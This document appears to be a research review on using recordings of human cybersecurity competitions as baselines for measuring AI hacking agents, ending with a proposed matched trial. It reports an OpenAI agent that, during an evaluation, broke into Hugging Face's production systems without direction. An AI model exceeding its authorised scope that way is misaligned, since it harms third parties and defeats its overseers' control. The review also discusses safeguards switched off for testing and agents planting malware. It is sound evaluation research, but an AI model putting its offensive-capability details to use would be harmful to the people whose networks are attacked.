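Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 attack-defense matches without human competitors on a platform from Hack The Box, a company that runs online hacking contests. In each 15-minute match, each team used one agent to defend its Linux machine and another to attack an identical one. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. People sometimes redirected an agent, so the matches were not fully autonomous.

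The matches produced 46 team results. Attackers got in 13 times, and defenders repaired at least one flaw 25 times. Teams made a repair and kept their services fully available in only 11 cases, and in seven of those they also kept the attacker out. Because both teams in a match faced the same machine, the 46 results are not fully independent.

For the 33 attackers who never got in, the time to first exploit is censored at the end of the match. The match tables record that the other 13 got in, but not when. Published excerpts show that the agents' logs have timestamps to the second, so the researchers could presumably calculate the missing times.

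Hack The Box does not list the flaws in its machines, and the researchers judged each match from the agents' logs, without independent records from the machines. As a result, when an attack failed, they could not always tell whether the defender had stopped it or the attacker had overlooked the flaw. Yam had the same difficulty with DEF CON services that never lost a flag.

The paper includes scores for every match, along with costs and playing times for most teams. Hack The Box discontinued the platform in June 2025, so it is now difficult to run the same matches with human players.

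### Thousands of competitors, few data

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that 958 human teams and 120 AI-assisted teams attempted at least one of the 36 challenges in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest the company ran in November 2025. People supervised the agents on the AI-assisted teams. The challenges were separate problems that no one was defending.

Hack The Box reports that AI-assisted teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human teams. It calculated this figure by dividing the AI-assisted teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge, then averaging the ratios. This method gives great weight to challenges that few teams solved. For example, if 4% of AI-assisted teams and 1% of human teams solve a hard challenge, and half of each group solves an easy one, the ratios are 4 and 1, which average 2.5, although the AI-assisted teams solved only about 6% more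 challenges per team. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the actual solve rates were 27% for AI-assisted teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

Hack The Box compares median solve times and finds AI-assisted teams 43% faster, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average. Both can be true if a few very late finishes raised the AI-assisted teams' mean. Each team's solve times would show whether this happened, but the briefing contains only summary figures and does not define when the clock started. The medians also leave out every team that failed to solve a challenge, so the problem with censored times applies here too.

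The top 5% of AI-assisted teams were about four times as fast as the top 5% of human teams. If Hack The Box took the top 5% within each group, this figure is based on six AI-assisted teams. However, the best human team solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best AI-assisted team.

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports 93 designated agent accounts across 54 teams in the company's annual contest for corporate security teams in 2026. These teams included 17 of the top 25, but only 46 of the agent accounts were active, and agent accounts submitted 4.2% of all flags. Hack The Box notes that strong teams may simply have been the first to adopt agents.

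The account label also shows only who submitted a flag. If an agent found a flag and a person submitted it, the database would list it under the person's account. The 4.2% could therefore be well below the agents' real contribution.

The median solve in this contest came 1,564 minutes after the start in 2024, 978 minutes in 2025 and 827 minutes in 2026. AI probably explains part of the drop, but the challenges and competitors also changed.

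### AI help inside human teams

Conversation logs between a player and a model can show who did what. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, collected such logs during a 24-hour contest on a university campus. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and received an AI assistant that offered several Claude models. The assistant saved 2,299 messages from 38 of them. The contest had 17 new challenges and, again, no defenders.

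Before the contest, 80% of the participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, players took a median of 23 seconds to reply with the output, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. A host log from such a player's machine would show commands run from a person's account at a person's pace, even though a model had written them.

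Players with more experience of AI still did better with the assistant, succeeding in 62% of their tasks compared with 27% for the less experienced. Some of the weakest players submitted the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. Such a player's machine might look idle for long periods because the activity was only in the chat.

Tang and colleagues also ran 12 agent setups, four programs with three models each, on the same challenges. The best scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours, enough for second place among the human teams. The four hours are the total time the agent spent working on each challenge. The human teams' clock ran for 24 hours, including any time they spent eating or sleeping, but their members could work on several challenges at once. The agent's apparent fivefold speed advantage is therefore only approximate.

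Each agent's attempt ended when it found the flag or reached a spending limit, which for one model was $3 on the first try, $5 on the second and $10 on the third. Failed attempts are therefore censored by cost rather than by time, and some might have succeeded later with a larger budget.

The best agent's developers later returned to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional help. It solved two more, for a total of 5,700 points, which would have won the contest. In one case, a person stopped it from trying to run a program that needed a screen and gave it a file that a firewall had blocked. Because the developers already knew where the agent had failed, this score is not comparable with those of teams that met the challenges for the first time.

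The researchers have released anonymized logs, the assistant's code and their scheme for classifying the messages, and they promise to release the challenges after publication. This is the most useful public record from any of these trials for studying how people and AI divide the work. The researchers do not list network traffic among the released materials.

### Claude as a defender

In 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions, two of which were defense contests with a live human red team.

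| Contest in 2025 | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Western Regional CCDC qualifier, February | Defend a network for 8 hours | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF, March | 41 challenges | 32 solved; 297th of 10,460 |
| Hack The Box AI vs Human, March | 20 challenges | 19 solved; 30th of 161 |
| Western Regional CCDC, March | Defend a network for 16 hours over two days | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF, April | Expert-level challenges | None solved |
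| DEF CON qualifier, April | Expert-level challenges | None solved |
| Airbnb, June | 30 challenges | 15 solved; 39th of about 180 |

Claude's rankings in the two defense contests are not fully comparable with the students'. In the qualifier, the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than the human teams, but an outdated tool hindered Claude. In the regional contest, Claude did not have to defend physical devices such as security cameras, because reproducing the students' exact setup was not feasible.

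One of Claude's failures would be hard to interpret from logs alone. A server in the regional contest displayed an animated text aquarium to anyone who logged in. The animation filled Claude's working memory each time, and the summary passed to the next copy of Claude left out what Claude had been trying to do. The server's log would probably show repeated logins with no activity after them, which an analyst might mistake for an automated check.

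In the Hack The Box contest, Claude started 32 minutes late because the researcher responsible for it was moving into a new apartment, a timing problem like that of the late-released DEF CON service. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have placed 22nd instead of 30th if it had started on time. The size of the field is uncertain. Anthropic reports 161 teams in total and dates the contest to March, whereas CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* counts 403 human teams in what appears to be the same contest and dates it to April.

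At the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and only two more over the next two days. A mean solve time would not show this pattern, so a comparison with human competitors requires the time of every solve.

In its published account, Anthropic gives Claude's results and a few charts of Claude's progress but does not mention releasing logs or traffic. A packet capture from either Western event, like the one released in 2018, could show how the red team treated Claude and the students if the sensor covered Claude's network.

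### Agents on both sides of the 2026 national final

Claude also defended a network at the national collegiate final in April 2026. According to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, Anthropic's team had up to 32 agents and little human help. The team came seventh of 11, competing against ten teams of eight students.

The red team consisted of seven security veterans. Two of them concentrated on the AI team while the others attacked the students, so the final ranking compares teams that faced different attackers.

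The attackers also used AI. One attacker planned the next stage of the attack while agents planted malicious software on several dozen machines, though an agent also installed it on the attacker's own computer. While another attacker was out buying lunch, an agent noticed that a team had installed a new program, found its default password and broke into the machine.

The Star does not mention a recording of the final's traffic, and LANDER's captures of the national finals end in 2017, before attackers had AI agents. If a recording exists, labels based on the red team's addresses would not separate the agents' actions from their operators', so an analyst would also need the agents' logs.

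### Newer agents without opponents

The agents in most of these trials are weak by current standards. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The network had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier simulated network, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

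The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The result therefore shows how well the model attacks a protected network that no one is actively defending. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes.

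Human times for comparison are also hard to find. The AI Security Institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete an earlier, easier range with 32 steps. A distribution of measured times would be more useful, since the DEF CON data show that skilled teams can differ widely on a single service.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI agent's results with those of people. In an earlier study at the research organization RAND, novices and technical users had eight hours and the help of 2025 chatbots, but almost never solved the harder challenges. In 2026 the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which solved each in under an hour. Because the people had AI help, their results do not show how well humans perform unaided.

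One of the agents' times may also be too short, because the model took advantage of progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Timing experiments therefore have to restore the target between runs. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests will probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

### A real intrusion with timestamps

In July 2026, during an evaluation of its attacking ability, an OpenAI agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The security company Akamai reports that the agent took 17,600 recorded actions over two and a half days without anyone directing it.

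This averages about 290 actions an hour, or one every 12 seconds, for 60 hours. The average doesn't show bursts, pauses or parallel actions. The 60 hours include nights, when most human contests require at least one side to stop under their schedules.

According to Akamai, both companies have published accounts of the incident, and Hugging Face's is a forensic timeline with commands, phases and timestamps. That makes it a rare public record of an AI attacker in a working company's systems. However, it covers only one intrusion, and no person attempted the same one for comparison.

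The agent's pace may also be weak evidence about the models that the AI Security Institute tested. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* describes the attacker as an unpublished OpenAI model with a reduced tendency to refuse cyber tasks. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

A researcher comparing this pace with that of the ten professionals on the university network would first have to count actions the same way for both, because one script can produce thousands of actions, as at DEF CON.

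## Whether these records can serve as a human baseline for AI attackers

The agent that broke into Hugging Face averaged about 290 actions an hour. To judge whether that is fast, a researcher would need to know the pace of many human attackers who worked separately under known conditions. The table below shows how close the public recordings come to providing that information.

Two of its rows come from outside the competitions covered so far. In iCTF 2008, a contest run by the University of California, Santa Barbara, 39 teams each tried to break into their own copy of the same network (Childers, Boe and colleagues, 2010). In *CUPID*, Lawrence, Ezeobi and colleagues recorded ten penetration testers on a mock company network with a deliberately vulnerable web application.

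| Release | Attackers | Live defenders | Records | Ground truth | Independent attacking teams | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Point CDX, 2009, 2016, 2017 | NSA-led red team | Students | Packets, logs | IDS alerts (2009); list of compromises (2016, 2017) | 1 | 2009 files no longer at their old address; others free |
| DEF CON finals, 2013–2021 | The competing teams | The same teams | Packets, game state | Stolen flags, by round | 20 in 2014, but many copied | Mostly free; some files have moved |
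| National CCDC finals, 2011–2017 | Professional red team | 9 or 10 student teams | Packets | Red team's subnets, 2011 only | 1 | On request |
| Regional CCDC events | Professional red team | Student teams | Packets | None | 1 | Free |
| Cyber Czech 2019 | Professional red team | 5 teams of 4 | Flows, host logs | Attack schedule; red team's addresses | 1 | Free |
| Locked Shields rehearsals, 2023, 2024 | Organizers' red team | Unclear for the recorded network | Flows, alerts; host logs in 2024 | Red team's addresses; accounts of attacks | 1 | Free |
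| CPTC finals, 2018, 2019 | Student teams | Usually none | Host logs, typed commands, alerts | Teams' reports | 6 and 10 | Free |
| iCTF 2008 | 39 teams | None | Packets, virtual machines | Unclear | 39 | Released by the organizers |
| CUPID | 10 penetration testers, plus scripts | None | Packets, flows | Attackers' addresses | 10 individuals | Free |

No public release has both live defenders and many independent attackers. Five of the nine releases record a single red team. Ten student teams defending copies of one network are a reasonable sample of defenders, but their attackers still count as one group. The other four releases have several attackers to compare, but of these only the DEF CON finals had live defenders, and the attackers there copied each other's exploits.

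### Success, timing, order and traffic

Whether these records can serve as a baseline depends on what the researcher wants to compare. The easiest thing to measure is success, meaning whether an attacker got in at all. DEF CON's records of stolen flags are the best evidence for this. In 2014, 13 of the 20 teams broke into the mail server, imap, within three days. If those teams were a random sample of strong teams, the true success rate would probably lie between 43% and 82%. An agent that succeeded in three quarters of its runs would fall inside that range. The CPTC data also support comparisons of success, since the organizers know which flaws they planted and each team's report lists the flaws that team found.

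Measuring how long attacks take requires a common starting point and a time for every team, including those that failed. The DEF CON database can provide both for a service whose release time is known. CPTC has complete timelines for fewer than half of the 2019 discoveries. The CUPID testers each had only an hour to attack, so their data can't show how long a harder break-in takes.

Even so, contest records could improve on some of the human times now used to test AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assigns each of its short hacking tasks the time an expert would need. AISI timed people on just over a third of these tasks, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The other times are experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low.

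Another source is the time of a contest's first solve. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used these times to estimate models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. A reader objected that first solves reflect the fastest team's speed rather than a typical expert's. Peters agreed and thought this might partly explain why the horizons were so much shorter than those for software engineering.

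The error can be large. In the 2014 finals, PPP broke into the service justify about half an hour after its release, while the median time was about six hours. Using the median instead of the first solve makes the task about 12 times longer, and so gives a model that can do it a much longer time horizon.

The order of an attacker's steps is harder to recover. CPTC is the only competition release with typed commands from several teams. The Locked Shields narratives and West Point's list of compromises can also help reconstruct it, but each describes one red team following the organizers' plan. Labeling the steps also introduces error, as the 2018 CPTC study showed, so a small difference between people and agents could come from the labelers.

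Almost every release lets researchers compare traffic features such as packet size and spacing. But traffic often reveals the tool rather than its user. A port scan by a standard program looks much the same whether a person or an AI agent started it. CUPID is useful here because Lawrence and colleagues recorded scripted and human attacks on the same network so that researchers could look for differences between them. If an agent's traffic differs from the human testers' traffic no more than the scripts' traffic does, the difference would be hard to attribute to AI.

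### Why the recordings are worth using

The usual tests of AI hacking use quiz questions, flaws in short pieces of code and standalone contest puzzles. Lin and colleagues argue that such tests ignore much of the complexity of attacking a working network. Attack-defense competitions include some of that complexity, because opponents repair services, block addresses and make mistakes under pressure. The teams also face identical systems, so differences in their results have fewer possible causes than differences between break-ins at separate companies.

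Recruiting people comparable to these competitors would be expensive. At the rate Lin and colleagues paid, $2,000 for up to ten hours, paying 20 teams of only five people for the 23 hours of play in the 2014 DEF CON final would cost about $450,000. The contest's prestige also attracts people whom a research budget might not.

Recordings from before 2022 have an advantage over new ones because the attackers had scripts and scanners but no language model to suggest the next command. Researchers recruiting today can't fully recreate those conditions. They can forbid AI help, but participants who normally work with it may have lost some practice at working alone, and a ban is hard to enforce on people using their own computers.

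### What the rules reward

Most contest rules reward speed and give attackers little reason to hide. At DEF CON, 15 of the 20 teams sent at least 96% of their stolen flags across the network as plain text or in Base64, which anyone can reverse. Yam had expected the teams to disguise their attacks so that rivals could not copy them. The teams also used simpler attack code than Yam had expected from such experienced players.

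Researchers therefore can't use these data to measure how cautious a human intruder would be inside a company, but they can compare the human players with an agent that plays under the same scoring. To study caution itself, organizers have to reward it. *Do You Feel Lucky?* describes a contest with 89 teams and over 1,000 students, which its organizers designed to study how attackers weigh risk against reward. If points depend on avoiding detection, both people and agents have a reason to try, and the recordings should show which of them succeed.

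### Scripts and planted flaws

Much of the "human" traffic came from programs. Scripts launched most of the successful attacks in the 2014 DEF CON final. Sangster and colleagues report that the NSA's attackers in 2009 used automated scanners such as Nessus and Nikto, although people directed the attacks.

Researchers can measure human activity in these records by counting decisions instead of packets. First successful attacks, changes of target and new versions of an exploit all show that someone made a choice. Removing all automated traffic would discard too much, because deciding what to automate is part of a skilled attacker's work, and AI agents write scripts too.

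Another objection is that organizers plant the flaws, so competitors know there is something to find. An intruder at a real company may search for days and find nothing. Jones and Conrad add that contest networks are small, designed for hacking rather than business, and often built by amateurs. An attacker's success rate on such a network is probably a poor estimate of its success rate elsewhere.

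Planted flaws are useful, though, for comparing people with agents. CPTC's organizers could determine that teams missed 45 of the 74 known flaws in 2018. On a working network, nobody can calculate the share an attacker missed, because the total number of flaws is unknown. The comparison is fair as long as the people and the agents are equally aware that flaws exist. It would be less fair if the agent's instructions named the vulnerable service and the human players had to find it.

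### A recording cannot fight back

A researcher can calculate the human baseline from a packet capture, but has to test the AI agent on running services. If the agent tries an exploit that no human team tried in 2014, the capture does not show how the service or its defenders would have responded.

Rebuilding the network solves part of this problem. Childers and colleagues released virtual machines and scoring software from their contests along with the traffic. If the 2008 machines still run, an agent could attack the same network that 39 human teams attacked. This works best for contests without defenders, where the attackers faced mostly the machines themselves.

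At DEF CON, a researcher would also have to recreate the opponents. For years with surviving program files and patch times, the researcher could put each repaired version of a service online in the round when its team originally installed it, so the agent would face the same repairs as the human attackers. But a team that repaired a flaw in round 120 may have done so because somebody had exploited it in round 110. If an agent had exploited the flaw in round 20, the same team might have repaired it in round 30. Replayed defenders would therefore make a fast agent look more successful than it would have been against people.

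### Old answers and new assistants

Public recordings also make it harder to compare agents with humans, because a model may have been trained on the answers. The 2014 captures contain working exploits for all four networked services, and players have published accounts of how they found the flaws. An agent that breaks into imap in two minutes may have found the flaw quickly, or it may be reproducing an exploit from its training data.

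If an agent's log shows that it sent a correct exploit before reading the program, it very probably remembers the exploit, although an agent that reads the program first may remember it too. Researchers can also write a new service of similar difficulty and see whether the agent is much slower on it. Only an unpublished service reliably prevents the agent from relying on memory, but there are no human times for such a service, so people would have to attack it too.

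Recent contests avoid old answers, but their human competitors may have AI help. The 2026 collegiate final had agents among both attackers and defenders, and a log may record an assistant's command under its user's name. AI policy is equally unclear about whether "human" performance includes AI help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many capability thresholds refer to automating expert-level work without specifying whether the experts have such help.

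Researchers could keep two baselines, one for people working without AI and one for people working with it. The older data belong to the first, but their age limits their use. The 2014 services ran on small ARM computers, and the workstations in CUPID ran Windows 7. Human attackers have also gained better tools since then. A small group of current players who have not read the published solutions could attack one of the old services without AI. Comparing their times with those from 2014 would show roughly how much human performance has changed.

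### How much 20 teams can show

Even if none of these objections rules out an old recording, it still covers few teams. The 2014 DEF CON times show how uncertain that makes an estimate of the median time for all teams of this kind, with the 20 finalists treated as a sample.

Each team has an even chance of being faster than that true median, as in a coin toss. The true median can be earlier than the sample's 6th fastest time only if at most five of the 20 teams beat it. The chance of this equals the chance of at most five heads in 20 tosses:

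(1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 2.1%

The chance that the true median is later than the 15th time is also 2.1%, so the range from the 6th to the 15th time contains the true median in about 96% of such samples. The intervals below apply this range to Yam's figures and are counted in five-minute rounds from the start of the event.

| Service | 6th time | 15th time | Width of interval |
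|---|---|---|---|
| wdub | Round 63 | Round 70 | 35 minutes of play |
| eliza | Round 51 | Round 100 | About 4 hours |
| justify | Round 174 | Round 246 | 6 hours |
| imap | Round 113 | After the end of the game | Unknown |

For imap, the data can't rule out that a typical team would have needed more than three days, because seven teams never broke in and the 15th time is therefore censored. The interval for justify is also wide in relative terms, running from about two to eight hours after release if the organizers released the service in round 149. An agent that took four hours could have taken twice as long as the typical team, or half as long.

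Copying probably made the wdub interval look better than it is, because the coin-toss calculation assumes that the teams' times are independent. The same may be true of imap, where four teams first scored in round 113. The eliza interval is more believable, because there seems to have been less copying.

Copying between teams can leave few independent times, and so very little information about the median. With six independent teams, a 95% confidence interval for the median time has to stretch from the fastest time to the slowest. With five, even that range contains the true median only 94% of the time.

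The same problem weakens the evidence from a single first-place finish. If an agent is no better than the human teams and all 21 competitors are independent, the agent has a one in 21 chance of coming first, or just under 5%. Beating all 20 teams would then be fairly good evidence that the agent is faster. If copying has reduced the 20 teams to the equivalent of five independent teams, that chance rises to one in six.

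A contest with more teams narrows the confidence interval for the median time, but slowly. With the 39 teams of iCTF 2008, an interval of almost 95% runs from the 14th to the 26th time, which covers the middle third of the results, compared with the middle half for 20 teams. Those 39 teams also had separate targets, which should have limited copying from captured traffic, although teams could still have shared solutions.

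### What a baseline should report

Contest records lack much of the information that published guidance on human baselines calls for. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for what developers should disclose when they test a model for dangerous chemical or biological abilities. They consider it fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. Drawing partly on work by Wei and others, they ask developers to report the number of people in the baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the time allowed, the tools and incentives provided, uncertainty measures, and any differences from the AI's test.

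The 2014 DEF CON data meet only some of these requirements. The number of teams is known, but not how many people worked on each service. The finalists had won an earlier contest or placed in the top ten of the official qualifier, so they represent elite players rather than professional penetration testers in general. Playing time is known to the nearest round, but the hours worked overnight are not recorded. Yam also notes that contest teams may use computers outside the game network and recruit friends over the internet, so even a team's size is uncertain.

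Whether an AI attacker outperforms the human baseline can depend on which people are in it. McCaslin and colleagues warn that poorly motivated or poorly equipped participants set the baseline too low, which makes the model look riskier than it is. DEF CON finalists could make it look less risky than it is, because an agent that performs worse than they do may still be better than most people who break into computers.

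*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That would suit a test of general abilities, but most such adults would never break into imap, so the baseline would be almost all failures. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) advises researchers to choose novices, experts or a mixture depending on the question. For an AI attacker, penetration testers would be a sensible expert group, and computer science students could show what less experienced people achieve.

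Cowley and colleagues also found that published comparisons often give few details about the human side. In one case, researchers tested a single person and then claimed that an image classifier had exceeded human performance. A comparison between an agent and one red team would also have a human sample of one, even if the red team had 30 members.

### A matched trial

Having people and agents attack the same new network would give a better baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving both the same instructions, response format and tools. Cowley and colleagues also advise using the same trials for both, and running a small pilot to check whether people understand the task or find it too tiring.

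The organizers would build a company network with unpublished flaws and give every attacker a separate copy. They would release no recordings until the trial was over, so that attackers could not copy one another's attacks from captured traffic. After each session, they would restore the network from a saved image so that no attacker could benefit from an earlier one's work.

The three groups of attackers would be people working alone, people with an AI assistant, and AI agents. The organizers would assign people to the first two groups at random, since volunteers who prefer to use AI may differ in skill from those who do not. All three groups would get the same briefing and scanning tools, and would lose points whenever the defenders correctly reported an attack.

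Every copy would also need live defenders, which would probably be the largest cost. The organizers should draw the defending teams at random and not tell them what kind of attacker they face. Some defenders would guess the kind of attacker from the speed of an attack, so the organizers should record these guesses and check whether the defenders who made them behaved differently. If the same defenders took part twice, they would need a different network each time, and half should face a person first and the other half an agent.

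The clock would start when the attacker gained access to the network, and every session would have the same length. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated attackers who have time to persist, because their matches lasted only 15 minutes. Eight hours without an overnight break would be more informative and still manageable for people in a day. The organizers would record breaks but leave the clock running, because an attacker's need for rest affects how fast it can break in. They could report working time separately.

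An agent would also need a spending limit, set high enough that runs rarely reached it. An attacker who gave up early would count as unsuccessful for the full eight hours. Treating the attacker as ordinarily censored from the time it gave up would assume that it could still have succeeded at the same rate as attackers who kept trying, which is unlikely for an agent that has reported that it is finished.

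Sensors at the edge of each copy and on its internal switch would record packets in both directions, and a central server would collect the host logs. All clocks would follow one time server. The attackers' own machines would save every command and its output. Human attackers would add short notes on what they were trying to do, while the AI agents' logs would include their messages and tool calls. For both groups, one command would count as one action, however many packets it sent. Sangster and colleagues warn that some competitors refuse to have their workstations monitored, so participants would have to agree to monitoring before joining.

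The analysis would use one result for each pair of attacker and service, even if the attacker stole the same flag 500 times. Repeated runs of one agent would measure how consistent that agent is, but would provide no evidence about other models and would not enlarge the human sample.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend setting the number of participants with a power calculation, which estimates how much data a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For two equal groups, a standard test comparing survival curves has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference if the total number of successful attacks is about

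31.4 / (ln r)²

where r is how many times likelier one group is to break in at any given moment. For r = 2, the two groups together need about 65 successes on a service. In 2014, the 20 DEF CON teams produced 13 on imap. For r = 4, about 17 successes are enough. A trial with 15 people and 15 agent runs could therefore detect a large advantage if most of them broke in, but it would probably miss a twofold one.
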